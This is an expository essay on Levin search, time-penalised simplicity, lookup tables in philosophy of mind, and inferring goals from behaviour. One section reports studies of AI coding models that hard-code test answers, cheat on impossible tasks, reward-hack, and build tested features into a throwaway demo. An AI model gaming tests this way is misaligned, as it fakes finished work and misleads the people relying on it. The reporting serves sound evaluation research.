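If some solution has d/π = c, the search examines at most c sequences before it finds a solution. This is because every sequence in the tree explored by then has d/π ≤ c, so d ≤ cπ. The path to each endpoint of this tree contains at most d sequences, so the whole tree contains at most the sum of d over its endpoints. That sum is at most c times the sum of the endpoints' probabilities, and so at most c, because those probabilities add up to at most one.

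The factor d is essential. Suppose the policy gives the first move on an endless path a probability of one half and every later move on it a probability of one. A search that ranked paths by probability alone would follow that path forever and never reach a solution elsewhere with probability one quarter. Because d grows with depth, the endless path ranks lower the further the search follows it, and the search eventually tries other moves.

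Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. With equal probabilities for all moves and a limit of 100,000 sequences per level, it solved 88 levels. With a trained network as the policy and no such limit, it solved all 1,000, although the network had solved only about the easiest 65 percent in training. LAMA, a conventional planner, also solved all 1,000 and examined about half as many sequences in total. Levin tree search examined fewer sequences than LAMA on 998 of the levels, about 2.7 million compared with 3.1 million, but the other two levels more than doubled its total.

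Those two levels show how much a bad policy can lengthen a search. If the policy gives a single necessary move a probability of one in a million, finding the solution takes a million times as much search. Orseau and colleagues reduced the total search by about a quarter by mixing in a 1 percent chance of choosing a move at random, which keeps every move's probability from getting too close to zero.

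Levin tree search also benefits little from having many solutions. Suppose a tree has two equally likely moves at every point, and half of all sequences of d moves are solutions. Choosing moves at random would find a solution quickly, but Levin tree search examines at least 2^d sequences first, because each solution is improbable by itself. The Solomonoff prior avoids a similar problem by adding up the weights of all the programs that print a string.

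*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves that the number of sequences examined can't be far below the guarantee, so it makes sense to minimize the guarantee when training a policy. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) gives a similar lower bound for a related quantity.

A language model can also be the policy. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, treated short pieces of reasoning as moves and used the model's probabilities for them. They compared Levin tree search with depth-first search, which follows one line of reasoning to the end before trying another. The problems involved stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting numbers, and the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of 28 comparisons and equally accurate in the other 7. The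 largest difference was in logical deduction, where one model solved 70 percent of the problems with Levin tree search and 49 percent with depth-first search.

The guarantee is less useful here than in Sokoban. The model generates at most three continuations at each point, so the search tree may never include the right one. The search also returns the first complete answer without checking it, so the guarantee only limits the time to reach some answer, which may be wrong. Levin's original search continues until an answer passes the check.

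### Hard-coded answers

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. The description is often a list of examples. Many synthesizers try programs from shortest to longest and return the first that fits. Others rank programs by speed. A superoptimizer, for instance, looks for the fastest machine code that does the same thing as an existing program.

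A synthesizer given only examples may return a lookup table, a program that hard-codes those examples. Suppose it receives m examples of the 20-bit device's behavior. Each takes 21 bits to store, 20 for the input and 1 for the answer. If the code takes another 200 bits, the program is 200 + 21m bits long, and we can assume it answers in 20 steps, like the complete table. The alternatives are the direct algorithm (600 bits and 1,000 steps), the brute-force search (300 bits and 2⁴⁰ steps) and the complete table (about a million bits).

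| Measure | Hard-coding scores best up to | What scores best after that |
|---|---|---|
| K (length) | 4 examples | Brute-force search |
| Kt | 6 examples | Brute-force search |
| K^t, limit 1,000,000 | 19 examples | Direct algorithm |
| KT | 65 examples | Direct algorithm |
| K^t, limit 100 | 49,932 examples | Complete lookup table |

With enough examples, penalizing length rules out hard-coding, because each new example lengthens the hard-coded program but not a general one. Penalizing time favors stored answers here too. If the direct algorithm is the only alternative, the hard-coded program is shorter for up to 19 examples, and it has the lower KT score until there are 65.

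Held-out examples, which the synthesizer never sees, are a much stronger test. On a new input, the hard-coded program can only return a default answer. If half of the correct answers are 1, its chance of passing 20 held-out examples is about one in a million. The brute-force search passes them all but takes 18 minutes per answer. Held-out examples combined with a heavy penalty on running time would therefore select the direct algorithm, even if the synthesizer had only ten examples to work from.

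Held-out examples become less useful each time they are reused. A synthesizer that tried a million hard-coded programs with different default answers against the same 20 held-out examples could easily find one that passes by luck. Held-out examples also provide little information when the given examples already cover most of the possible inputs. Superoptimizers largely avoid the problem because they start with an existing program and can check that the replacement agrees with it on every input.

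In its training on ones and twos, OOPS first patched its code and later found a general program. For the first five cases, it kept adding to its earlier code until it had more than twenty instructions. For the sixth, it found a recursive program of five instructions that handled all the cases so far, and this program then solved the remaining 24 in about 20 milliseconds. Finding it had taken ten times as long as finding all the patches. OOPS can extend stored code without having to find that code again, so the difficulty of finding each patch depended, in effect, only on the new part of the explanation, even though the whole was long.

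### Special-casing by AI coding systems

Language models that write code often receive a set of visible tests along with their instructions, so they too can hard-code answers. They seem to do this very rarely in ordinary programming contest problems. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports only two instances among solutions by several models in several programming languages, after another language model flagged suspicious code and people inspected every flagged case. Both instances were by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule and, when one visible test contradicted it, added a special case for that input.

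A nearly correct rule with a special case is harder to detect than a complete lookup table, because the special case adds little to the program's length and almost nothing to its running time. The rule may also pass most held-out tests.

Special-casing is much more common when no correct program can pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks altered so that any solution that passes must be cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. This is consistent with the contest results, because hard-coding has little benefit when a correct program is easy to find, but may be one of the few ways to pass when no correct program can. Since the tasks rule out honest solutions by design, their cheating rates can't be applied to everyday programming.

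*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of shortcuts, including attempts to change a task's constraints. Shortcut rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer models have since replaced all three. Because the benchmark counts several kinds of shortcut together, these rates don't measure how often the models hard-coded answers.

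Any such rate also depends on how researchers recognize hard-coding. *SpecBench* (2026) subtracts the share of held-out tests that a program passes from the share of visible tests it passes. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check each type of query separately, and the held-out tests check whether the types work together. An honest program with a bug can also have such a gap, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't treat failure on held-out tests as enough evidence of cheating. It uses a monitor that reads the code and flags programs that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers. The rate is the share of confirmed cheating among programs that pass the visible tests, because a model that can't pass them would otherwise appear honest.

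A system can also pass the tests without storing any answers in the product the user requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents asked to write a software library. When the agents could run the tests as they worked, they built the tested features into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Held-out tests of the demonstration might not reveal this, because they would also run the wrong program.

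### A language model as the reference machine

Levin complexity can also measure how hard it is for a particular language model to produce a given text. In *The Value of a Prompt*, the cryptographer Rafael Pass replaces the universal machine with such a model and counts thinking tokens (those the model writes while reasoning) instead of steps. For a text z and one run of the model's thinking, the complexity is

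min over t of { log₂ 1/P(z after t thinking tokens) + log₂ κ(t) }

Here P is the probability that the model writes exactly z if its thinking stops after t tokens, and κ(t) is the compute such an attempt uses, measured in tokens. Because the model's thinking varies between runs, Pass takes the median over many of them.

The term log₂ 1/P corresponds to program length. A language model samples its words from its probabilities, and we can treat the random bits used for sampling as a program. The shortest program that makes the model output z is less than two bits longer than log₂ 1/P.

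Someone who repeats an attempt until z appears needs 1/P attempts on average, and so expects to use κ(t)/P tokens. The complexity is the logarithm of this number at the best stopping point. Levin search and Levin tree search use the same quotient of time and probability.

Suppose that each attempt takes 50 tokens plus any tokens used for thinking. Without thinking, a model writes the right answer once in 1,024 attempts, so it needs 51,200 tokens on average. After 1,000 tokens of thinking, it succeeds half the time and the average falls to 2,100, so the complexity is about 11 bits. If a hint gives the same success rate after only 200 tokens of thinking, the average falls to 500 and the complexity to about 9 bits. Pass calls this difference of about 2 bits the value of the prompt. It means that the model needs about a quarter as many tokens to produce the answer with the hint.

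Unlike ordinary Levin complexity, this quantity is feasible to estimate, because the model supplies the probability of z without a search through programs. By Pass's theorem, 300 runs with the prompt and 300 without it are enough to place both estimated medians between the true 40th and 60th percentiles with about 99 percent probability.

The drawback is that the measure depends on the machine. Switching between universal machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but no such bound holds for switching between language models. A text that one model has memorized may have a complexity of a few bits for that model and thousands for another. The measure also leaves out the computation used to train the model and the information stored in it. A low score therefore shows that the text is easy for this model to produce, not necessarily that it has a simple explanation.

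Pass illustrated the measure on twelve grade-school mathematics problems with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The prompt was the first step of a correct solution, and the model attempted each problem 64 times with the prompt and 64 times without it. For six problems, the prompt had positive value at all three percentiles that Pass highlighted (the 20th, 50th and 80th). In five of these six, the prompt made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, and helped only because it reduced the thinking the model needed. For the other six problems, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. The sample is too small to show how useful such hints are in general, but it shows that ignoring thinking time can make a helpful prompt look harmful.

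The measure also has a degenerate case. Suppose a model can prove a theorem unaided, and someone adds a long random string to the end of the proof. A prompt that contains the string then gets a very high value, although it contributes nothing to the mathematics. Pass's remedy, where possible, is to measure the cost of producing any proof that a checking program accepts, instead of one exact text. This makes the measure similar to Levin's original search, and just as dependent on the quality of the check. If the check for a piece of software consists only of visible tests, it also accepts a program that hard-codes their answers, and a prompt that lists those answers could get a very high value.

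## Lookup tables and waterfalls in the philosophy of mind

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up every reply, much like a program that hard-codes the answers to its tests. He used this example to argue that a machine could respond sensibly to whatever the other person types without being intelligent.

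### Block's machine

In one thought experiment, programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In another version, the conversations form a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might type.

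Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it types. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

A convincing table has to store delays as well as words. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A judge could catch a machine that answered both equally fast. The table therefore records how long the arithmetic would take a person, although the machine does no arithmetic.

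### The size of the table

English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute (Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). At those rates, 1,500 bits is 300 words, or a minute and a half of conversation. There are 2¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversation histories of that length, or roughly 10⁴⁵¹, while the observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms.

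The tree version is smaller because it needs entries only for what the judge might type, which determines the machine's replies. If the judge supplies half of the 1,500 bits, about 10²²⁶ entries remain, which is still far too many. Block estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations lasting a full hour.

As with the table of sums, length alone is enough to reject this one, and only a very tight time limit could favor it.

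### Is logical possibility enough?

Block answered the objection about size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, however impractical it may be. He added that the machine might even be physically possible, because its tapes could fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replied that current physics rules this out, because a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

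The reply about logical possibility seems right about definitions, but it gives us no reason to suspect that an actual machine that converses well is a lookup table. Shieber accepts Block's logical point and asks how long a conversation would have to last to rule out a table in practice. By a generous estimate, the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 bits, or 140 words, which take less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would rise only to about four minutes. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarizes a later calculation as allowing "no more than a few seconds".

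A small table could contain one good conversation by luck, so Shieber bases this conclusion on a random sample of conversations. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that succeeds can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, and a table covering that many would be too large to exist.

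One could therefore add to the definition that an intelligent system must not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block anticipated this and argued that anyone who adds this condition concedes his main point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition would be either too strict or too lenient. If the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, since our brains may cope only because our conversations are short. If it only has to postpone that growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify. Shieber's figures make it much less likely that a plain table would qualify, but they don't affect Block's first argument. Anyone who prefers short programs has already conceded his main point, because a program's length is also a fact about what is inside the system.

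A limit on size also fails to exclude other odd machines. Block imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It solves the same equations over and over, so its size doesn't explode as the conversation gets longer. He thought this computer was arguably not intelligent either. A measure of simplicity that included running time would count against it if a more direct program gave the same replies. But his intuition is shakier here than with the table, and Shieber reports that Block later thought a related claim, about simulating a person's neural processes, went too far.

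McDermott questions the conclusion that the table itself has no mind. An automatic procedure could build the table by computing an intelligent program's replies in advance. No programmer would have thought of the replies, so we couldn't credit their cleverness to the programmers. On this view, the table might just be an optimized version of the original program, with whatever mental states that program had. The original program computes only the replies that a conversation needs, while the table's builder has to compute about 10²²⁶ of them beforehand. A measure that counts only lookup time leaves out nearly all of that work, but including it doesn't settle whether a table of stored replies can think.

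In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues more modestly that, because the table is finite, a program that passes the conversation test must exist in the mathematical sense. So anyone who says that no computer could pass must argue that passing would take too much time, memory or code. Aaronson also considers the view that a compact program would have a mind where a giant table would not, because only concepts and reasoning could make the program so compact. He finds this view extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

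### Finding a program in a rock

Block's machine at least produces the replies, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which). If he was right, every program would be running everywhere, so it would be pointless to ask which one explains a behavior.

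*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains Putnam's proof. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so that over seven minutes it goes through the sequence ABABABA. Outside influences keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If s₁ to s₇ are its physical states in the seven successive minutes, we can define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, and we could get any other sequence by choosing a different mapping. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar.

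The mapping from the rock's states to the automaton's is a lookup table, which can't be written without already knowing the whole run. For a million steps through an automaton with 1,024 states, the table takes ten million bits. A shorter mapping could use the rule "run the automaton for as many steps as minutes have passed", but then it would contain the automaton. In both cases, the rock is used only to count minutes. Attributing the computation to the rock while ignoring the mapping is the same mistake as counting the length of an interpreter but not the program it runs.

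Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs, and nothing about Putnam's rock guarantees this. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the example of multiplication. A multiplier has to give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so finding 3 × 3 = 9 in one run of a system isn't enough to show that it multiplies.

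But Chalmers himself shows that this requirement is weaker than it looks. To implement an automaton without inputs, a system needs only a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. To implement an automaton with inputs, it needs the right outputs, a dial and a record of every input so far. For example, one machine might answer zero to every input, while another tests whether each input is prime and then answers zero regardless. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements the prime tester, because we can map each possible record to the state that the tester would have reached.

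To block such cases, Chalmers requires states to have separate parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of parts. A fake implementation can still meet this condition if every part stores the entire previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the system then triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers is fairly content with this, because no physically possible system is likely to grow that way. He is still troubled that such a system is logically possible, and Block relied on the same sort of possibility.

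Some philosophers also doubt that unused possibilities should matter at all. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as any given run of an automaton. Chalmers cites Tim Maudlin's question of whether disconnecting an idle part, which changes what a system would have done with other inputs, could remove a conscious experience the system is having now. This is a problem for theories that identify experience with computation. It matters less for explanations of behavior, since an explanation of why a calculator displays 9 should also let us work out what it would have displayed if someone had pressed different keys.

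### Aaronson's test with and without the waterfall

Aaronson asks how much computation the mapping requires. Suppose that a waterfall takes each of n possible initial states, numbered 1 to n, to a different final state. For any rearrangement σ of those numbers, we can label the final state that follows initial state i with the number σ(i), so that the waterfall "computes" σ. This σ could encode the moves of a good chess player.

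To get chess moves out of the waterfall, we would need a program that translates a position into an initial state and the final state into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any such program would in effect play the chess itself. For every program that plays chess with access to the waterfall, he expects there to be an equally good one that uses similar time and memory without it. We can write this as a comparison of two costs:

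- C₁ is the time and memory that the best translating program needs when it can consult the system, with each consultation counted as one step.
- C₀ is the time and memory that the best program needs without the system.

The system contributes substantially to the answers if C₀ is much larger than C₁, and contributes nothing if the two are about equal.

Passing the device a 20-bit question and reading its answer takes about 21 steps, while the direct algorithm takes 1,000 steps without the device. If a waterfall replaced the device, the translator would need 1,000 steps with or without the waterfall. It could instead store the complete lookup table and answer in 20 steps, but it wouldn't need the waterfall for that either. Compared with storing the table, using the device would save a million bits of memory rather than time.

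The comparison also rules out the zero-answering machine that kept a record of its inputs, even though that machine meets the requirement about unobserved inputs. A translator has to run the prime test to turn the record into the prime tester's states, and it could run the test just as easily without the record. The comparison rules out the system that triples in size at every step too, without relying on the size of the universe.

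Stoica (2023) describes a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes it into the results for all the others. He argues that all these computations happen equally when the program carries out just one. This is hard to accept for the 20-bit device, because one answer is a single bit, so the decoder would have to do nearly all the computation for the other 1,048,575 answers.

Block's lookup table, however, passes this test. A translator who has the table only needs to relay text back and forth, but would otherwise have to work out the replies. The table therefore explains the conversation in a way that a waterfall could not, even if the table has no intelligence.

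### Why efficiency should matter

One possible objection is that the amount of computation needed for the translation is a fact about the reader, not the waterfall. On this view, whether a process is going on inside a system doesn't depend on how easily anyone could read it.

Aaronson answers that the test concerns the best possible translator, not any particular observer, so the result follows from how the physics of waterfalls relates to the rules of chess. Suppose a computer receives encrypted chess positions and returns encrypted moves, which cryptographers can make it do without decrypting the data. Anyone with the key could translate the moves with little computation. If everyone lost the key, the moves would look like noise, but that translation would still exist and the computer would still be playing chess. The test should therefore count the computation needed to run the best translator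 and not the computation needed to find it, just as K^t does for the shortest program.

Aaronson's proposal about translation is a good explanation of where a system's useful answers come from, but it is less convincing about consciousness. Someone who thinks experience depends only on a system's internal activity can accept the whole proposal and still deny that it bears on experience.

The test also assumes reasonable encodings of positions and moves, since an encoding could contain the solution. Aaronson gives the example of writing whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, which would make factoring trivial. He argues that every computational problem requires choosing an encoding, and that a waterfall problem whose encoding requires solving chess is no longer just a waterfall problem. We can fix the encoding before we choose the system, and use the same one for the waterfall, the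 computer and the program that works alone.

Another weakness is that the claim about waterfalls is a conjecture. Proving it would require showing that no use of falling water speeds up chess computations, and limits on what efficient programs can do are notoriously hard to prove. The claim is still very plausible, because nobody has suggested any connection between waterfalls and chess.

### Easy computations

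A more serious problem arises when the computation is easy. Entering two numbers into a calculator and copying out the sum takes about as many steps as adding them digit by digit. C₁ and C₀ are then about equal, which would imply that calculators don't add.

Aaronson points to the same difficulty in complexity theory. Researchers wanted to identify the hardest problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning those that would help to solve all the others. But if the program that translates one problem into another may itself use polynomial time, it can solve the original problem without help, so every problem in the class counts as hardest. The usual remedy is to use a weaker translator, for example one whose working memory is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For a million-bit input, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson concludes that philosophers'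 claims that two computations are equivalent are meaningful only if the translator is too weak to do either computation itself.

Even that translator can add, because it only has to keep track of its position and the carry. For a calculator we would need a weaker translator, perhaps one that relabels each digit separately, so that the calculator would have to do the carrying. But a translator that is too weak may fail to read a working computer that stores its results in compressed form. Someone therefore has to choose how strong the translator may be, much as someone has to choose the limit in K^t. The choice also matters for artificial neural networks, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the mappings are unrestricted.

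Theorems about weak translators also concern how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, but an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on it would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which technically counts as easy because it is a constant. He replies that results about growth are usually a good guide to practice. For one device, though, we have to compare actual numbers of steps.

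Finally, a system can pass the test without being much of a computer. Watching where the water in a waterfall goes is easier than calculating it, so C₀ is much larger than C₁ for questions about the waterfall's own flow. But *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies that a thrown rock computes its own trajectory. By its criterion, a computing system needs an organized way to take in problems and give out answers, and physical states that reliably represent abstract ones. A waterfall also lacks these, so someone who accepts the criterion would treat saved computation as necessary but not sufficient for computing.

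## Inferring a person's goals from their actions

People often act against their own goals because they forget things, misjudge their chances or plan too few steps ahead. To infer someone's goals from their actions, an observer therefore has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for simple explanations is enough to determine both. They found that explanations with opposite goals can be almost equally simple, and that this remains true when running time is counted.

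### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann use two functions to describe a person. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p represents how the person decides, including all of their skill and biases. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

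Suppose Ann orders lunch every day from a menu of 16 dishes. A sensible explanation might be that she wants tasty, cheap food but is prone to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Ann might similarly order a more expensive dish after seeing a large number on a passing bus. In this explanation, the reward function covers taste and price, and the planner includes the anchoring.

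Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, including what Ann would order for lunch in situations that never come up. More observation can't help, so the only task left is to split π into a planner and a reward function. Without some further restriction, any reward function R is compatible with π, even one that rewards Ann for starving, because there is always a planner that returns π when given R. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it is given.

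This is a serious problem for a machine that acts on Ann's behalf. The machine's regret is the reward she loses because it doesn't follow the best policy for her. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Even when the planner is known, behavior reveals the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). For example, a bonus for entering a situation doesn't change Ann's choices if leaving it carries an equal penalty. Watching someone choose optimally in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind that comes from an unknown planner, because a suitable planner can explain any set of choices in any set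 of environments.

### Three degenerate pairs

Preferring the simplest explanation might narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and the reward together. They then construct three pairs that explain any policy:

- **The indifferent pair (p_π, 0).** The planner ignores the reward and always returns π, and the reward is zero for everything. Ann wants nothing, and would order the same lunch whatever she wanted.
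- **The greedy pair (p_g, R_π).** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Ann wants exactly what she orders and never makes a mistake.
- **The anti-greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π).** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Ann dislikes every lunch she orders and always makes the worst choice.

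All three pairs reproduce every lunch Ann chose, but none of them includes taste, price or anchoring. A machine that relied on the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for Ann. With the greedy pair, it would help her repeat her mistakes, and with the anti-greedy pair it would try to get her to eat anything except what she had chosen.

### Why they are close to the shortest pair

To prove that these pairs are simple, let (p, R) be the shortest pair that explains π. A program that produces this pair can then apply p to R to get π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, they wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and add a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, they add a test of whether an action matches the policy and a loop that finds the best action. The anti-greedy pair needs the same test and loop, with two signs changed.

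These instructions are the same for every policy, so their length is at most some constant c. Therefore

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Since no pair is shorter than (p, R), all three are within c bits of the minimum.

Like the constant in the invariance theorem, c depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit the result to languages in which the constructions are short. This restriction seems reasonable, because in most ordinary languages the greedy planner is a loop that stores the best action found so far.

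A constant can still matter, since a 20-bit difference in length makes one explanation about a million times more likely than another under the Solomonoff prior. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest pair, but not that one of them is the shortest.

### Reversing the goal

The same method gives a more troubling result. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p by

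−p(R) = p(−R)

The planner −p treats every reward as p would treat a reward of the opposite sign. If the pair (p, R) explains a person's policy π, then so does (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The two pairs produce the same behavior but imply opposite goals. Each can be turned into the other by changing two signs, so their complexities differ by at most a constant.

In Ann's case, the sensible explanation might pair a reward of taste minus price with a planner that usually picks the dish with the highest value. The reversed explanation pairs a reward of price minus taste with a planner that usually picks the dish with the lowest value. It implies that Ann wants expensive, unpleasant food and almost always fails to get it. The reversed explanation is no longer than the sensible one, since it only swaps two terms and replaces "highest" with "lowest".

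This argument holds whether the sensible pair is simple or complex. Even if that pair were the shortest explanation of Ann's lunches, its reversal would be at most a few bits longer.

### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate pairs, though they give only informal arguments for this. If they are right, a preference for short explanations would favor the wrong answer. A sensible pair, in their sense, is one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they note that defining this exactly would probably already solve the problem.

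One argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about biases. From Ann's planner and reward, we could calculate how far each of her choices falls short of the best one. Her planner must therefore specify how strong the anchoring is in each situation, and in the experiments it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers. Ann's choices never fall short with the indifferent and greedy pairs, and they always fall short by the same amount with the anti-greedy pair.

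Another argument is that people disagree about which pair is sensible. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing the opposing argument. Even the order of survey questions affects the values people report.

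Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behavior to goals for a very long time without finding one.

Disagreement between people is probably the best of these arguments, because if two cultures split the same policy differently, at most one of their answers can be the shortest pair. The argument about biases shows that the sensible pair is long, but the shortest pair might be long too. The history of failure is weak evidence, because a short rule can be very hard to find.

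### Adding running time

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the result still holds when running time counts. They adapt Kt and KT to planner-reward pairs by counting the combined length of the two programs and the time it takes to run the planner on the reward.

As an invented example, suppose that the best program for Ann's policy has 5,000 bits and takes 10,000 steps to choose a lunch. Leaving out the few bits and steps that the constructions add, the scores are:

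| Pair | Steps | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 10,000 | 5,013 | 15,000 |
| Greedy or anti-greedy | 160,000 | 5,017 | 165,000 |
| Greedy or anti-greedy, with source code | 10,000 | 5,013 | 15,000 |

The indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself, since its planner never uses the reward. It also scores about as well as any other pair can. If the sensible pair is a short, fast way to calculate Ann's choices, the indifferent planner can run the same calculation and return the result. The indifferent pair's program is then slightly longer than the sensible pair's and takes almost the same time. A time penalty depends on how much work a program does, not on whether we label that work "planner" or "reward", so it can't distinguish the two pairs.

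The greedy pair is slower because its planner calls the reward program for each of the 16 dishes, and each call runs the whole policy to check whether the dish matches. Running the policy 16 times instead of once adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits under Kt. Under KT, the 15 extra runs add 150,000 to the score, which makes the greedy pair more than ten times as complex as the indifferent pair. With a million possible actions, the extra runs would add only about 20 bits under Kt, but the KT score would include the full running time of almost a million extra runs.

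### Letting the planner read the source code

Armstrong and Mindermann eliminate the extra runs by giving the planner the reward's source code instead of just its values. They write the reward program as W(α), where α is the program for the policy. The wrapper W runs α and checks whether its answer matches the proposed action. They then modify the greedy planner to check first whether the reward program has this form. If it does, the planner extracts α, runs it once and returns the answer. Otherwise, it compares the actions as usual.

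The modified planner returns the same actions as the original for every reward function, so mathematically it is still the greedy planner. But with this reward program, it runs the policy only once. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair. Under both Kt and KT, all three degenerate pairs then score only slightly worse than the policy itself.

To a programmer, this is an ordinary optimization, similar to the partial evaluation that removes an interpreter's overhead. It is much less convincing as an account of a person, because a planner is supposed to turn goals into actions and this one never uses a reward value. It only reads the policy out of the reward program, so the greedy pair has become the indifferent pair with the policy stored in a different place.

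One could require planners to use only reward values, but a reward program that can store its last answer would still allow a shortcut. It could run the policy for the first dish and reuse the result for the other fifteen. If we rule out memory as well, KT gives the greedy and anti-greedy pairs much worse scores. But the indifferent pair uses none of these shortcuts and remains as simple as before, so the main result doesn't depend on the assumption about source code.

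Other restrictions on complexity also fail to exclude some of these pairs. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is a simple loop. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, which would divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

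### Time penalties and reversed goals

A time penalty doesn't separate a goal from its reversal either. If Ann's planner compares 16 rewards and keeps the highest, the reversed planner compares the negatives of those rewards and keeps the lowest. Each step in one planner has a counterpart in the other, so they take equally long.

At worst, the reversed version has to change a sign each time it looks up a reward. For Ann, that would add 16 steps to 10,000, which is 16 points under KT and about 0.002 bits under Kt. Under K^t, the two versions would differ only if the time limit fell within those 16 steps. Even this small difference doesn't show which goal is right, because someone could write the reversed version first and get the sensible one by changing the signs.

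### Kokotajlo's objection

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the constructions but objected to the conclusion that simplicity is not enough. He pointed out that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to produce the policy. Every degenerate pair has to contain a program for the policy. If the shortest such program runs the sensible planner on the sensible reward, then the degenerate pairs contain the sensible pair plus something more, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first.

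Kokotajlo thought a measure that includes running time might be more suitable than program length alone, because a human mind has limited time. He imagined a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate our world and write out one person's complete policy. A program that simulates that universe and reads out the policy could be very short, but we would learn nothing from it about the person's mind.

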